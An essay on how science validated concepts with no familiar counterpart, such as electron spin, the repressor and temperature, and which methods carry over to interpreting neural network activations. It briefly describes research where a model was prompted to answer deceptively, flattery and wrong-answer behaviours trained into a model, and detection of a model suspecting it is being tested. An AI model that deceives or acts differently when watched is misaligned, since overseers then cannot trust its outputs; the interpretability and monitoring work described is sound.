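# How science validated concepts that had no familiar counterpart, and which of its methods work inside neural networks

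## What it means to validate a concept nobody holds

A theoretical concept describes something that nobody observes directly. Scientists know it through its role in a theory and through effects they can measure. One example is electron spin, which began in 1924 when the physicist Wolfgang Pauli gave the electron a new property with two possible values. He called it a "two-valuedness not describable classically". Physicists already described an electron with three quantum numbers, which made physical sense because they related to the electron's motion around the nucleus, as the American Physical Society notes in *January 1925*. Nobody could name a motion that Pauli's fourth number related to. In his Nobel lecture, *Exclusion principle and quantum mechanics* (1946), Pauli recalled that most physicists found the exclusion principle, the rule he built on this property, hard to understand because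 nobody had given the property a meaning in terms of a model. They had to decide whether to accept the property without one.

Validating a concept means gathering evidence that it picks out something real and does what its proponents claim, whether or not anyone finds it familiar. Researchers who study the inside of artificial neural networks now have to do this too, because a network may rely on patterns that match no category people use.

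### Familiar, understood, supported by evidence

People may object to a strange concept because it is unfamiliar, because nobody understands it, or because no evidence supports it. These objections are easy to confuse, but only the last bears directly on whether the concept is right.

A concept is familiar when people can match it to something they already know, usually a picture or an everyday object. People understand a concept when they can derive its consequences, say why it holds and tell where it stops applying. Evidence supports a concept when observations match what we would expect if the concept referred to something real, and would probably have been different if it did not.

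The word "spin" suggests a familiar but misleading picture of the electron as a small rotating ball. Giulini (2007), in *Electron Spin or "Classically Non-Describable Two-Valuedness"*, warns against taking the term literally in the classical sense. Pauli's exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons in an atom from sharing all four quantum numbers, had strong evidence but an incomplete explanation. It accounted for the closed electron shells behind the periodic table and earned Pauli the Nobel Prize. Yet in his Nobel lecture, he still called it a deficiency that he had never been able to deduce the principle from more general assumptions.

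People can also come to understand concepts that were unfamiliar to them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes an experiment with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. Researchers extracted from it concepts that human players did not have, and successfully taught them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world title.

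Scientists gather evidence for a concept in four main ways. Prediction means deriving measurable consequences from the concept and checking them, ideally consequences that nobody used in constructing it. The best example is electron spin, which physicists accepted because its numerical predictions were right, before they could picture it. Intervention means deliberately changing one thing, holding others fixed as far as possible, and observing the result. Geneticists did this to establish the repressor, a molecule that switches off genes in bacteria. Mathematical coherence means that the concept is well defined, free of contradiction and consistent with accepted theory. Rudolf Clausius's entropy is the clearest case. Convergence means that measurements of the same quantity agree even though they rest on different assumptions. Entropy is again the best example, since values from heat measurements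 generally agree with values that chemists calculate from the spectra of molecules.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the activation for that input. In a large language model the list has thousands of entries, so each activation is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Researchers look in that space for features, which are units of information that they often treat as directions. The further an activation extends along a feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

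A number in the list seldom stands for only one thing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) connect this with the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions. They treat it as a hypothesis, not an established fact about large language models.

Suppose a toy network's activation has only two numbers and holds three features: A along the direction (1, 0), B along (0, 1) and C along (−0.6, −0.8). A responds to French text, B to digits, and C to a mixed set of inputs that nobody has managed to describe. An input with A at strength 2 and B at strength 1 produces the activation (2, 1). An input with C alone at strength 5 produces (−3, −4).

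We can read off a feature by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results, with a negative sum counted as 0. For the activation (−3, −4), this correctly gives 0 for A, 0 for B, and 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 for C. The rule gives wrong values when A and C occur together. With A at 2 and C at 5, the activation is (−1, −4), and the rule gives 0 for A and only 3.8 for C. Three features can therefore share two dimensions only if those that interfere rarely occur together.

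Nobody knows a real network's directions beforehand, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find them. It approximates each activation h as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a feature's direction, taken from a large learned dictionary, and each f is that feature's strength. Training minimises the squared difference between h and the sum, plus a penalty on the total of the strengths. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero, so a few features account for each activation.

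Researchers can then intervene in two ways. Ablation removes a feature's contribution by replacing h with h − fd. Steering adds or strengthens a feature by replacing h with h + sd, where the researcher chooses the strength s. Either way, the rest of the network runs as usual and the researcher looks for a change in the output.

If the rest of the toy network outputs only the second number of the activation, the output for (2, 1) is 1. Ablating B gives (2, 0), and the output falls to 0. Ablating A gives (0, 1), and the output stays at 1 because the network doesn't use A, even though anyone can read A from the activation. Steering with C at strength 5 gives (−1, −3), and the output drops to −3, although nobody can say what C is.

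### Features without a word

Feature C is a realistic case. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on a task, and the network can use any regularity that helps, including ones that people never noticed or never needed. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, so the set of human concepts changes over time. Freiesleben points to image classifiers that exploit predictive textures people do not use, and concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, and add that researchers have barely studied the concepts that lack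 one.

In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move in the second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues offer this move as an intuition for concepts that people lack, but a surprising move does not show that a general concept lay behind it. The chess experiment is better evidence, because the grandmasters learned something they could reuse. However, its designers looked for concepts that people could learn, so it cannot show how many concepts AlphaZero has that people could not learn.

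One objection to this idea is that a long enough description in ordinary language could capture any feature. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true but reply that a paragraph-long description is too cumbersome to think or talk with. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, also objects, and would not call something a concept if humans cannot comprehend it. That is mostly a disagreement about the word, since a researcher would still need to find out whether the thing exists and what it does.

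The opposite danger is that a familiar label makes a feature feel understood without adding any evidence for it. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model whose value correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of a text, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

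### Four claims about a feature

Someone who finds a feature, with or without a name, can make four claims about it. They run roughly from weak to strong:

1. Researchers can read the feature from the activations.
2. The network uses it.
3. It plays a stated role in what the network does.
4. It corresponds to something in the world.

Researchers usually show that a feature is readable with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations alone. A successful probe indicates that an activation carries information about that property, in a sense long used in philosophy. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that smoke carries information about fire in this sense, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. But an activation can carry information that nothing later in the network depends on.

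Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found a case of this in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 80 layers. They had the model play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning a research study. Each speaker was a high-school student, a junior researcher, a researcher or a professor. None stated their credentials, so the only clue to a partner's expertise was how the partner wrote. A probe at layer 8 identified the partner's level with an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.25 for guessing and 0.32 for a classifier that used only surface features of the text.

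Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of conversations that differed only in one participant's expertise, added the difference between their activations at a single layer, and scored how much of it reached the last layer, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The score was 0.01 at layer 8, where the probe was most accurate. It exceeded 0.90 from layer 40 onward, where the probe's accuracy was near chance.

Some of that rise is built into the method, since a change made close to the last layer has little computation left to pass through. The scale also depends on a probe at the last layer, and probes for this property do poorly in that part of the network. The effect on the model's words is therefore stronger evidence. Late changes replaced about one in three of the five most probable next tokens (words or pieces of words), while changes at layer 8 replaced almost none. These results come from one model and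 a small set of conversations that the model itself wrote, but they are enough to show that a probe can give an excellent result even when what it detects has almost no influence on the output.

A network can also use information that probes can barely recover. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count objects, then copied activations from a picture of two objects into a run on a picture of one. At a middle layer, copying the activation of the object that both pictures shared changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though probes could recover little about the count from such activations. In the final layers, probes could recover the count from these object activations with over 90% accuracy, but copying them changed nothing. So a failed probe does not show that a network lacks the information. An ablation that leaves behaviour unchanged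 does not show that the network makes no use of the information either, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a second copy elsewhere may sustain the behaviour.

Proving that a model uses a concept does not establish what role the concept plays. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False". They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they aligned with a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers. Ablating features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

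So the network does use the features on both lists, but it is less clear whether they represent what is true. In a test on 800 statements, ablation changed "True" to "False" 86 times and "False" to "True" only 4 times, and the answers became no more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues think the features carry a truth signal, but the figures are equally compatible with features that merely favour the word "True".

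A claim about a feature's role must describe what the feature does precisely enough to exclude rival descriptions that fit the same evidence. Räz gives the example of an image network that may be responding to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where people see a plane. Photographs of planes can't be used to tell which one the network responds to, because they contain both. Barez and colleagues propose three tests for a stated role. Removing the feature should damage the behaviour, keeping it while replacing everything else should preserve the behaviour, and other behaviours should stay much the same.

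Even a feature that passes all three may not track what its role suggests. Freiesleben mentions image classifiers that tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A feature in such a network could be necessary and sufficient for the answer "wolf" without tracking anything about wolves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the direction inside the network, from its content, the condition outside the network that it stands for. Ablation and steering act on the vehicle. To learn about the content, a researcher also has to vary what the images show, for instance by including wolves on grass and huskies in snow. That experiment is easy to design because we already have the words "wolf" and "snow", whereas for a feature like C, someone must first find another way to say what it is supposed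 to track.

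## Defining an unfamiliar concept so that it can be tested

Researchers cannot define a theoretical concept that has no familiar counterpart by pointing to an example or naming something similar. The concept still needs a definite meaning, because otherwise its supporters could count almost any result as a success. Scientists and philosophers have tried to define such concepts by a measuring procedure, by their role in a theory, and by slowly refining both the concept and the instrument that measures it, using each to correct the other.

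### Definition by measuring procedure

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. Under such an operational definition, length, for example, is the number we get by laying a rod end to end along an object and counting. Bridgman was responding to relativity. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, until Einstein asked how anyone would find out and showed that the answer depends on the observer's motion. Bridgman wanted to make sure that no other concept in physics rested on a hidden assumption like that.

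Operational definitions suit unfamiliar concepts because they require no picture. Anyone who can carry out the procedure can use the term.

Bridgman's rule causes problems when scientists measure length in a second way. Nobody can lay rods to the Moon, so astronomers measure that distance with light and angles. Bridgman accepted that different operations strictly define different concepts, and he kept a single name only because the results agree where both procedures apply. Every new instrument would therefore create a new concept. A physicist could not say that a gas thermometer measures temperature better than a mercury one, because each would be correct by definition about its own quantity. Scientists also treat agreement between instruments as evidence that both respond to the same thing, and Bridgman's rule makes it hard to explain why they should.

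Features in a sparse autoencoder are first defined operationally. "Feature 4,123" means whatever strength this autoencoder computes for entry 4,123 in its dictionary. This definition is precise, but researchers who train a second autoencoder on the same network often get a partly different dictionary. If the procedure alone defines a feature, they cannot ask whether both autoencoders found the same one.

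### Definition by role in a theory

In *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a logical problem with simple operational definitions. Suppose "soluble" means "if we put it in water, it dissolves". In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so a wooden match that burned up without ever touching water would count as soluble. Carnap instead defined the term only for things that are put in water, which leaves its meaning open for everything else. He later held that theoretical terms get a partial meaning from the whole theory and the rules that connect it to observations.

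Frank Ramsey showed in *Theories* (1929) how to state a theory without using its new terms. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), David Lewis turned this into a method for defining those terms. He divided a theory's vocabulary into the new terms it introduces and the old terms people already understood. The old terms do not have to describe anything observable.

The repressor shows how the recipe works. The bacterium *E. coli* makes large amounts of an enzyme that digests lactose only when lactose or a similar substance, called an inducer, is present. The biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained this by supposing that a gene called i makes a repressor. To define the term:

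1. State the theory with the new term in it. Gene i makes the repressor, and the repressor shuts off synthesis of the enzyme unless an inducer is present.
2. Replace the new term with a variable. Let T(x) stand for "gene i makes x, and x shuts off synthesis of the enzyme unless an inducer is present". Only old terms remain.
3. Claim that something fits the description: ∃x T(x), or "there is an x such that T(x)". This is the Ramsey sentence.
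4. Attach the name. "The repressor" means the one and only x such that T(x).

The third step makes a claim about bacteria that experiments can refute, while the fourth is only a decision about how to use a word. Neither step requires knowing what x is made of. Jacob and Monod at first suspected that the repressor was RNA, and the definition needed no change when it turned out to be a protein.

A definition of this kind fails if nothing fits it. Some mutant bacteria make the enzyme all the time, and Monod originally favoured the idea that they produce their own inducer. If that had been right, normal bacteria would have lacked only this extra inducer, and gene i would not have made anything that shuts off synthesis, so the term "the repressor" would have referred to nothing.

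The definition also fails if more than one thing fits it. A cell copies gene i into messenger RNA, then uses the RNA to build a protein. If either is missing, the cell makes the enzyme even without an inducer. So if "x shuts off synthesis" means only that synthesis goes on when x is missing, both the RNA and the protein fit. Under Lewis's 1970 rule, the term would again name nothing, though he later relaxed the rule. Biologists can solve the problem by adding that x must itself bind the inducer, which only the protein does.

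Each condition added to a definition excludes rivals but makes it more likely that nothing fits exactly. Even without an inducer, *E. coli* makes a few molecules of the enzyme, so nothing shuts off synthesis completely. Lewis let a term name whatever comes close enough to fitting, provided that nothing else comes equally close. This also lets scientists make small corrections to a theory without changing what its terms refer to. Lewis gave no exact measure of "close enough", however.

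The mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper objection in 1928 when criticizing Bertrand Russell. If we claim only that some relations with a certain structure exist, we claim almost nothing, because any large enough collection of objects has relations with that structure. So the old terms have to tie the definition to particular things, as "gene i", "enzyme" and "inducer" do here.

The same failures occur in the toy network from the previous section. Its activation has two entries, its output is the second entry, and its nameless feature C lies along the direction (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose we define C only by its effect, as the direction of length 1 that lowers the output by 0.8 when we add it at strength 1. Both (−0.6, −0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) fit this definition. If we require a drop of 1.2 instead, no direction fits, because a direction of length 1 can't have an entry below −1.

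We can choose between the two candidates, (−0.6, −0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), by adding a condition about inputs. One input in C's mixed set produces the activation (−3, −4), which is 5 times the first candidate and not a multiple of the second. A usable definition of C can therefore list the inputs that activate it and state what it does to the output, without naming what those inputs have in common.

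### Correcting the concept and the instrument together

Bridgman's approach requires a trustworthy procedure and Lewis's requires a theory, but the first people to measure temperature had neither. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they would have needed a thermometer they already trusted. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they resolved this circularity through a process he calls epistemic iteration.

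Investigators of temperature began with the sensation of hot and cold. Early instruments showed only whether one thing was hotter than another, and people placed some trust in them because they mostly agreed with sensation. People then used the instruments to correct sensation, for example when the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. Later, investigators developed numerical scales with fixed points such as the boiling point of water, which they had to make more stable by controlling how the water boiled.

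In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without assuming which was right. He reasoned that thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using the theory of heat engines, and physicists used that theory to correct the gas thermometers they had relied on in developing it.

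Chang's account explains how research can start from a poor definition and still make progress. It also avoids Bridgman's problem, because a new instrument can improve on an old one while measuring the same quantity. The main objection is that researchers could correct their concept and instrument until the two agree perfectly and still be wrong. Chang judges each round by whether it brings improvements such as greater precision, consistency and scope, and does not promise that iteration leads to the truth.

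Iteration also needs a starting point that is roughly right. Everybody can feel heat, but nobody has a sensation of feature C.

### Functional concept proxies

*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) defines what networks learn by the role it plays. A proxy stands in for something else only for certain purposes, as when a colleague votes for you at a meeting but does not take over the rest of your job. A functional concept proxy is something in a network that plays the same causal roles as a concept on a certain set of tasks, but fails to do so on some task outside that set.

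Boge gives two reasons for not simply calling it a concept. First, some philosophers tie concepts to consciousness, and there is little evidence that networks are conscious. Second, people and animals can combine their concepts freely and enrich them by connecting them to others. A network might recognise dogs in ordinary photographs without having connected "dog" to "leg" and "fur", and so fail on a picture that requires the connection.

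This gives researchers something to test, because they can alter a task step by step and see where the proxy breaks down. But the definition is permissive. Boge grants that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", although only because its designers built it in. Researchers also don't have to locate the proxy, since good performance can be reason enough to suppose that something in the network plays the role. In Lewis's terms, good performance supports the Ramsey sentence without showing that only one thing fits, and a researcher who wants to ablate the proxy has to know which thing it is.

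Concepts that no human holds are harder to define. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners. Boge describes the reverse, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in which a network succeeds by using features of the data that are real and general but that no human has a concept for. One of his examples is AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, two thirds of its predictions were as accurate as experiments. Yet a staff member of Foldit, a protein-folding game, said that AlphaFold had not directly increased our understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. If AlphaFold2 uses such a feature, we cannot define it by comparison with a human concept that plays the same role, so somebody has to work out the role from scratch.

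### New words defined by examples

One way to start is to collect examples of a concept and train a model on what they have in common. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by adding new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding, so the researchers added a token with a new embedding for each new word. They added the request "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap, to 700 questions. They paired each question with answers that showed the intended concept and with the model's usual answers. Training adjusted only the new embedding to make the intended answers more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the usual ones.

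For one concept, the example answers were about one sentence long (1.2 on average), while Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences. On 100 new questions, the new word cut the average to about two sentences, closing 98% of that gap.

The researchers could then ask Gemma what the new word meant. In an early, informal trial, one of the synonyms it gave for the single-sentence word was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell to 15.8 sentences. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, also gave shorter answers, with the median falling from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they look odd or unrelated to people but affect the model in a similar way to the original word. "Record", another synonym that Gemma offered for a single-sentence word, had no effect, so odd words do not shorten answers automatically.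 Both models come from Google, so the result does not show that "lack" would work on other companies' models.

Plug-in evaluation replaces the new word with the model's own description of it and measures how much of the effect remains. Hewitt and colleagues also did this with longer descriptions. They asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word and had a Gemini model condense the replies into one instruction. The table shows what share of the gap between normal answers and examples each substitute closed.

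| Concept taught by examples | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Long descriptions score nearly as well as the new words on average, but a description can score well without being correct. The description for "wrong answers" scored 127%, meaning it made Gemma's answers more wrong than the examples. It included instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters, which produces wrong answers but is not what "wrong" means. Two different instructions can get the same score, just as two directions in the toy network had the same effect on the output.

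Many of the synonyms may also reflect how training began more than what the model learned. The embedding for "short answers" started as a copy of the one for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The embedding for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone", but those two words closed at most 2% of the gap. The plug-in test was needed to tell which of these words had any effect.

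Most of these concepts already have ordinary names, but Hewitt and colleagues also trained a new word for one that does not. It refers to answers that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers instead put five examples in the prompt. They trained this word together with words for "short" and "numerical", and could then combine all three in a single request. The combined score was 0.48 for the new words and 0.39 for examples in the prompt. Boge regards this kind of recombination as a mark of real concepts, but the evidence here is weak because the new words did clearly better on only one of the three pairs.

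The same examples can fit more than one concept. In a blog post about this work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt notes that Gemma's answers are less terse when the prompt explicitly asks for a single sentence than when it uses "lack" or the new word. So the model had apparently learned something closer to "terse" than to "one sentence long", although the researchers had selected the examples for length. Hewitt adds that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned. Also, because researchers choose the examples, the method creates a word for a pattern in them and does not by itself identify a feature that the network was already using.

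### Translating activations into ordinary words

A newer method starts from the activations themselves. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model at Anthropic. One copy turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Anthropic explains that nobody can check the text directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the researchers measure how accurately the second copy rebuilds the activation. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

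Such a translation gives researchers a hypothesis in words that they can test in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another case, the translation suggested that the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the translation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time.

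Practical uses like these fit a wider change of direction at Anthropic. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of explaining networks completely by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. That makes tools that inspect activations directly, as translation does, more urgent. Another reason was that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision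 for Interpretability* (2025).

A translation can include false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, it may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims usually fit the passage's theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

A more basic problem is that training rewards only reconstruction, so the text need not be true or even readable. It stays readable because the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalised large departures from that style. In principle, the two copies could still use a word as Gemma used "lack", with a meaning that helps reconstruction but misleads a human reader. Accurate reconstruction would not reveal this. If an activation contains something that no human has a concept for, the text can only describe it indirectly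 with existing words or leave it out. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 means that 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations is missing from the reconstruction, and the score alone cannot show whether the missing part matters.

Researchers can still treat the text as a crude first instrument and correct it, as scientists corrected early thermometers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something like this when they used translations to detect whether a model suspected it was being tested. They could not observe the suspicion directly, so they checked whether the readings changed as expected. Signs of suspicion appeared more often in test conversations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. They knew what to expect because people already understand what a test is. For a concept that nobody holds, researchers would first have to work out, from a definition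 of its role, which inputs should raise the reading and which should lower it.

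## Electron spin: accepted for its numbers before anyone could picture it

In 1924 Pauli gave the electron a two-valued property, which he defined only as whatever let an electron be in either of two states when its orbit was already fixed. Over the next four years, without ever having a picture of the property that worked, physicists gave it a definite size, found that their calculations with it were wrong by a factor of two, traced the mistake to relativity, and derived the property from a more general equation.

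### Why Pauli gave up on the atomic core

Atoms emit light at sharply defined wavelengths, called spectral lines, when an electron drops from one energy level to another. In a magnetic field the levels split, and so do the lines, which is called the Zeeman effect. Physicists could explain a split into three lines before quantum mechanics, because an electron circling a nucleus is a small loop of current and therefore a magnet. Many atoms produce more complicated patterns, which physicists called the anomalous Zeeman effect. For example, one of sodium's two yellow lines splits into four and the other into six.

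The anomaly came down to one number, g, which compares an object's magnetism with its angular momentum, or quantity of rotation. The scale is set so that an orbiting electron has g = 1. If everything in an atom had g = 1, every line would split into three. Alfred Landé found that he could reproduce the real patterns by treating sodium as an outer electron with g = 1 and a core (the nucleus and the ten inner electrons) with g = 2. In modern form, the g of a whole level is then

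g = 1 + [J(J + 1) + S(S + 1) − L(L + 1)] / 2J(J + 1)

Here L is the angular momentum of the outer electron's orbit, S that of the core and J the total, all in units of ħ (Planck's constant divided by 2π). The upper levels of the yellow lines have L = 1, S = 1/2 and J = 3/2 or 1/2, so their g is 4/3 or 2/3 respectively. The lower level has L = 0 and g = 2. These unequal values produce the four and six lines. But the core's magnetism was thought to come from orbiting electrons too, and nobody could explain why its g should be 2.

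Pauli recalled in his Nobel lecture that the core explanation was the orthodox one and that Bohr had adopted it. Pauli's argument against it, which Giulini reconstructs, used relativity. The innermost electrons of a heavy atom move at a large fraction of the speed of light. This increases their mass, so they have more angular momentum for the same magnetism and a lower g. For an innermost electron in mercury, element 80, the value falls from 1 to 0.812. The core's g should then be 2 × 0.812 = 1.62, or 1.81 if the anomaly is an extra 1 added to the normal value. Spectroscopists' measurements of heavy elements, accurate to about one per cent, fitted only g = 2.

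Pauli concluded that closed shells of electrons contribute no magnetism or angular momentum, and he attributed the anomaly to the outer electron instead. Landé's formula stayed the same, except that S now described the outer electron. That electron moves slowly, so the conflict with relativity disappeared.

This was a severe test of the core model, because nobody had designed the model with fast inner electrons in mind. It gave much weaker support to two-valuedness, since any account that put the anomaly outside the core would also have survived. Pauli knew how little he had explained. That December he wrote to Bohr that his account was nonsense, but "no greater nonsense than the usual conception" (quoted in Gustafson 2004, *Wolfgang Pauli 1900 to 1930*).

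### A rotating electron, proposed twice

Early in 1925 Ralph Kronig, a young physicist visiting from Columbia University, suggested to Pauli that the electron rotates. According to Leiden University's *Discovery of electron spin*, Pauli replied that the idea was very clever but had nothing to do with reality. Kronig's calculations also disagreed with experiment by a factor of two, and he did not publish.

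That summer in the Netherlands, Samuel Goudsmit was teaching George Uhlenbeck about atomic spectra. Uhlenbeck recalled in *Fifty Years of Spin* that it bothered him that physicists used one theory for hydrogen and another for every other atom. Goudsmit then worked out what hydrogen's energy levels would be if it resembled sodium. The energies were the same as in the accepted theory, but the rules for jumping between levels changed. One newly permitted jump explained a strong line in the spectrum of ionised helium. The old rules forbade that line, and Goudsmit recalled in *The discovery of the electron spin* that theorists had blamed it on poor experiments.

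When Goudsmit then explained Pauli's four quantum numbers, Uhlenbeck reasoned that each number must correspond to a degree of freedom, an independent way of moving. Goudsmit, who never passed his mechanics exam, asked him what that term meant. Motion through space accounted for three of the numbers, so Uhlenbeck reasoned that the fourth had to be a rotation of the electron itself.

Their note of 17 October 1925 gave every electron an angular momentum of ħ/2 and a g-factor of 2. They took this g-factor from the one previously assigned to the atomic core rather than deriving it, and listed it as a requirement that any future model of the electron would have to meet.

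Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit's longer letter to *Nature*, *Spinning Electrons and the Structure of Spectra* (1926), set out what spin explained. Sodium and similar atoms have doublets, pairs of energy levels very close together, which correspond to the two ways the spin can point relative to the orbit. The gap between the two levels should grow as the fourth power of the nuclear charge, which makes it 16 times wider in ionised helium than in hydrogen. X-ray spectra contain two kinds of doublet, and the older theory gave no reason for them to appear separately. With spin, one kind comes from a difference in the shape of the orbit and the other from the direction of the spin. Spin also explained the Zeeman patterns, including how they change in stronger magnetic fields.

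Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit also admitted in a footnote to their 1925 note that the electron's surface would have to move much faster than light. In their 1926 letter, they admitted that the calculated doublets were twice as wide as the observed ones.

### A surface faster than light

The first of these faults came from Hendrik Lorentz, the senior figure in Dutch physics. Physicists of the time estimated the electron's size by assuming that its mass comes from the energy of its electric field, which gives a radius r of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. A solid sphere of mass m whose equator moves at speed v has an angular momentum of (2/5)mrv. If this equals ħ/2, then

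v = 5ħ / 4mr ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁰ metres per second

which is about 171 times the speed of light. Uhlenbeck remembered Lorentz's figure as about ten times. Ordinary mechanics cannot give so low a value for that radius, since even a thin ring with all its mass at the rim would need about 69 times. A smaller electron makes matters worse. Giulini notes that experiments have found no structure in the electron down to about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, and the surface of a sphere that small would have to move nearly 500,000 times faster than light.

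Uhlenbeck wanted to withdraw the note, but his professor, Paul Ehrenfest, had already sent it off. Ehrenfest told him that he and Goudsmit were young enough to get away with a stupid mistake.

Physicists could keep using the idea of spin because calculations of Zeeman patterns and doublets need only the angular momentum ħ/2 and g = 2, not the electron's radius. Only these two numbers were what philosophers call working posits, the parts of a theory that a successful prediction depends on. Bohr took a similar view in December 1925, when he told Uhlenbeck that Lorentz's calculations raised "just classical difficulties" which the real quantum theory would remove. *Spinning Electrons*, an early textbook chapter, reports that the astronomer Arthur Eddington did not think relativity forbade the electron's surface speed, since relativity limits only the speed of energy and signals.

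Lorentz's objection later became the standard textbook reason for denying that spin is a rotation. Giulini examined the argument and found that nobody had completed it. The calculation above treats the electron as a ball of ordinary matter. If the electron's mass comes from its electric field, the field also carries some of the angular momentum and some of the effects of whatever force holds the charge together.

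Giulini worked this out for a charged shell. If the calculation leaves out the force that holds the shell together, g lies between 1.5 and 1.83 as long as the surface moves slower than light. Including that force lets g reach 2.25 before sound in the shell would have to travel faster than light, so a g of 2 is not in itself impossible for a classical object. But the second calculation holds only for slow rotation, and slow rotation would require a charge far more than 16 times the electron's. Giulini knew of no exact calculation for fast rotation. The usual argument against the classical electron still has a gap, though Giulini does not want to bring the model back, since the electron's radius would be far too large for modern experiments to have missed.

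### Doublets twice too wide

The other fault was harder to dismiss because it concerned a number that spectroscopists had measured. Soon after the 1925 note appeared, Werner Heisenberg wrote to Goudsmit to praise his courage and ask what he had done with the factor of 2. Goudsmit did not know what Heisenberg meant. Neither he nor Uhlenbeck had tried to calculate how wide the doublets should be.

Einstein, who was visiting Leiden, gave them the hint they needed. A nucleus at rest has an electric field, which exerts no twist on a stationary magnet. From the electron's point of view, however, the nucleus is moving. A moving charge is a current, and a current produces a magnetic field. The spin can point along this field or against it, and the two directions have different energies. For a single electron around a nucleus of charge Z, the gap comes to

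gap = g × 5.84 Z⁴ / n³L(L + 1)

where n is the number of the level. The unit is waves per centimetre, which physicists use for small differences in energy. For the second level of hydrogen, n = 2, L = 1 and Z = 1, so the gap is 0.365 × g. With g = 2 that makes 0.73 per centimetre, but the measured gap is about 0.365.

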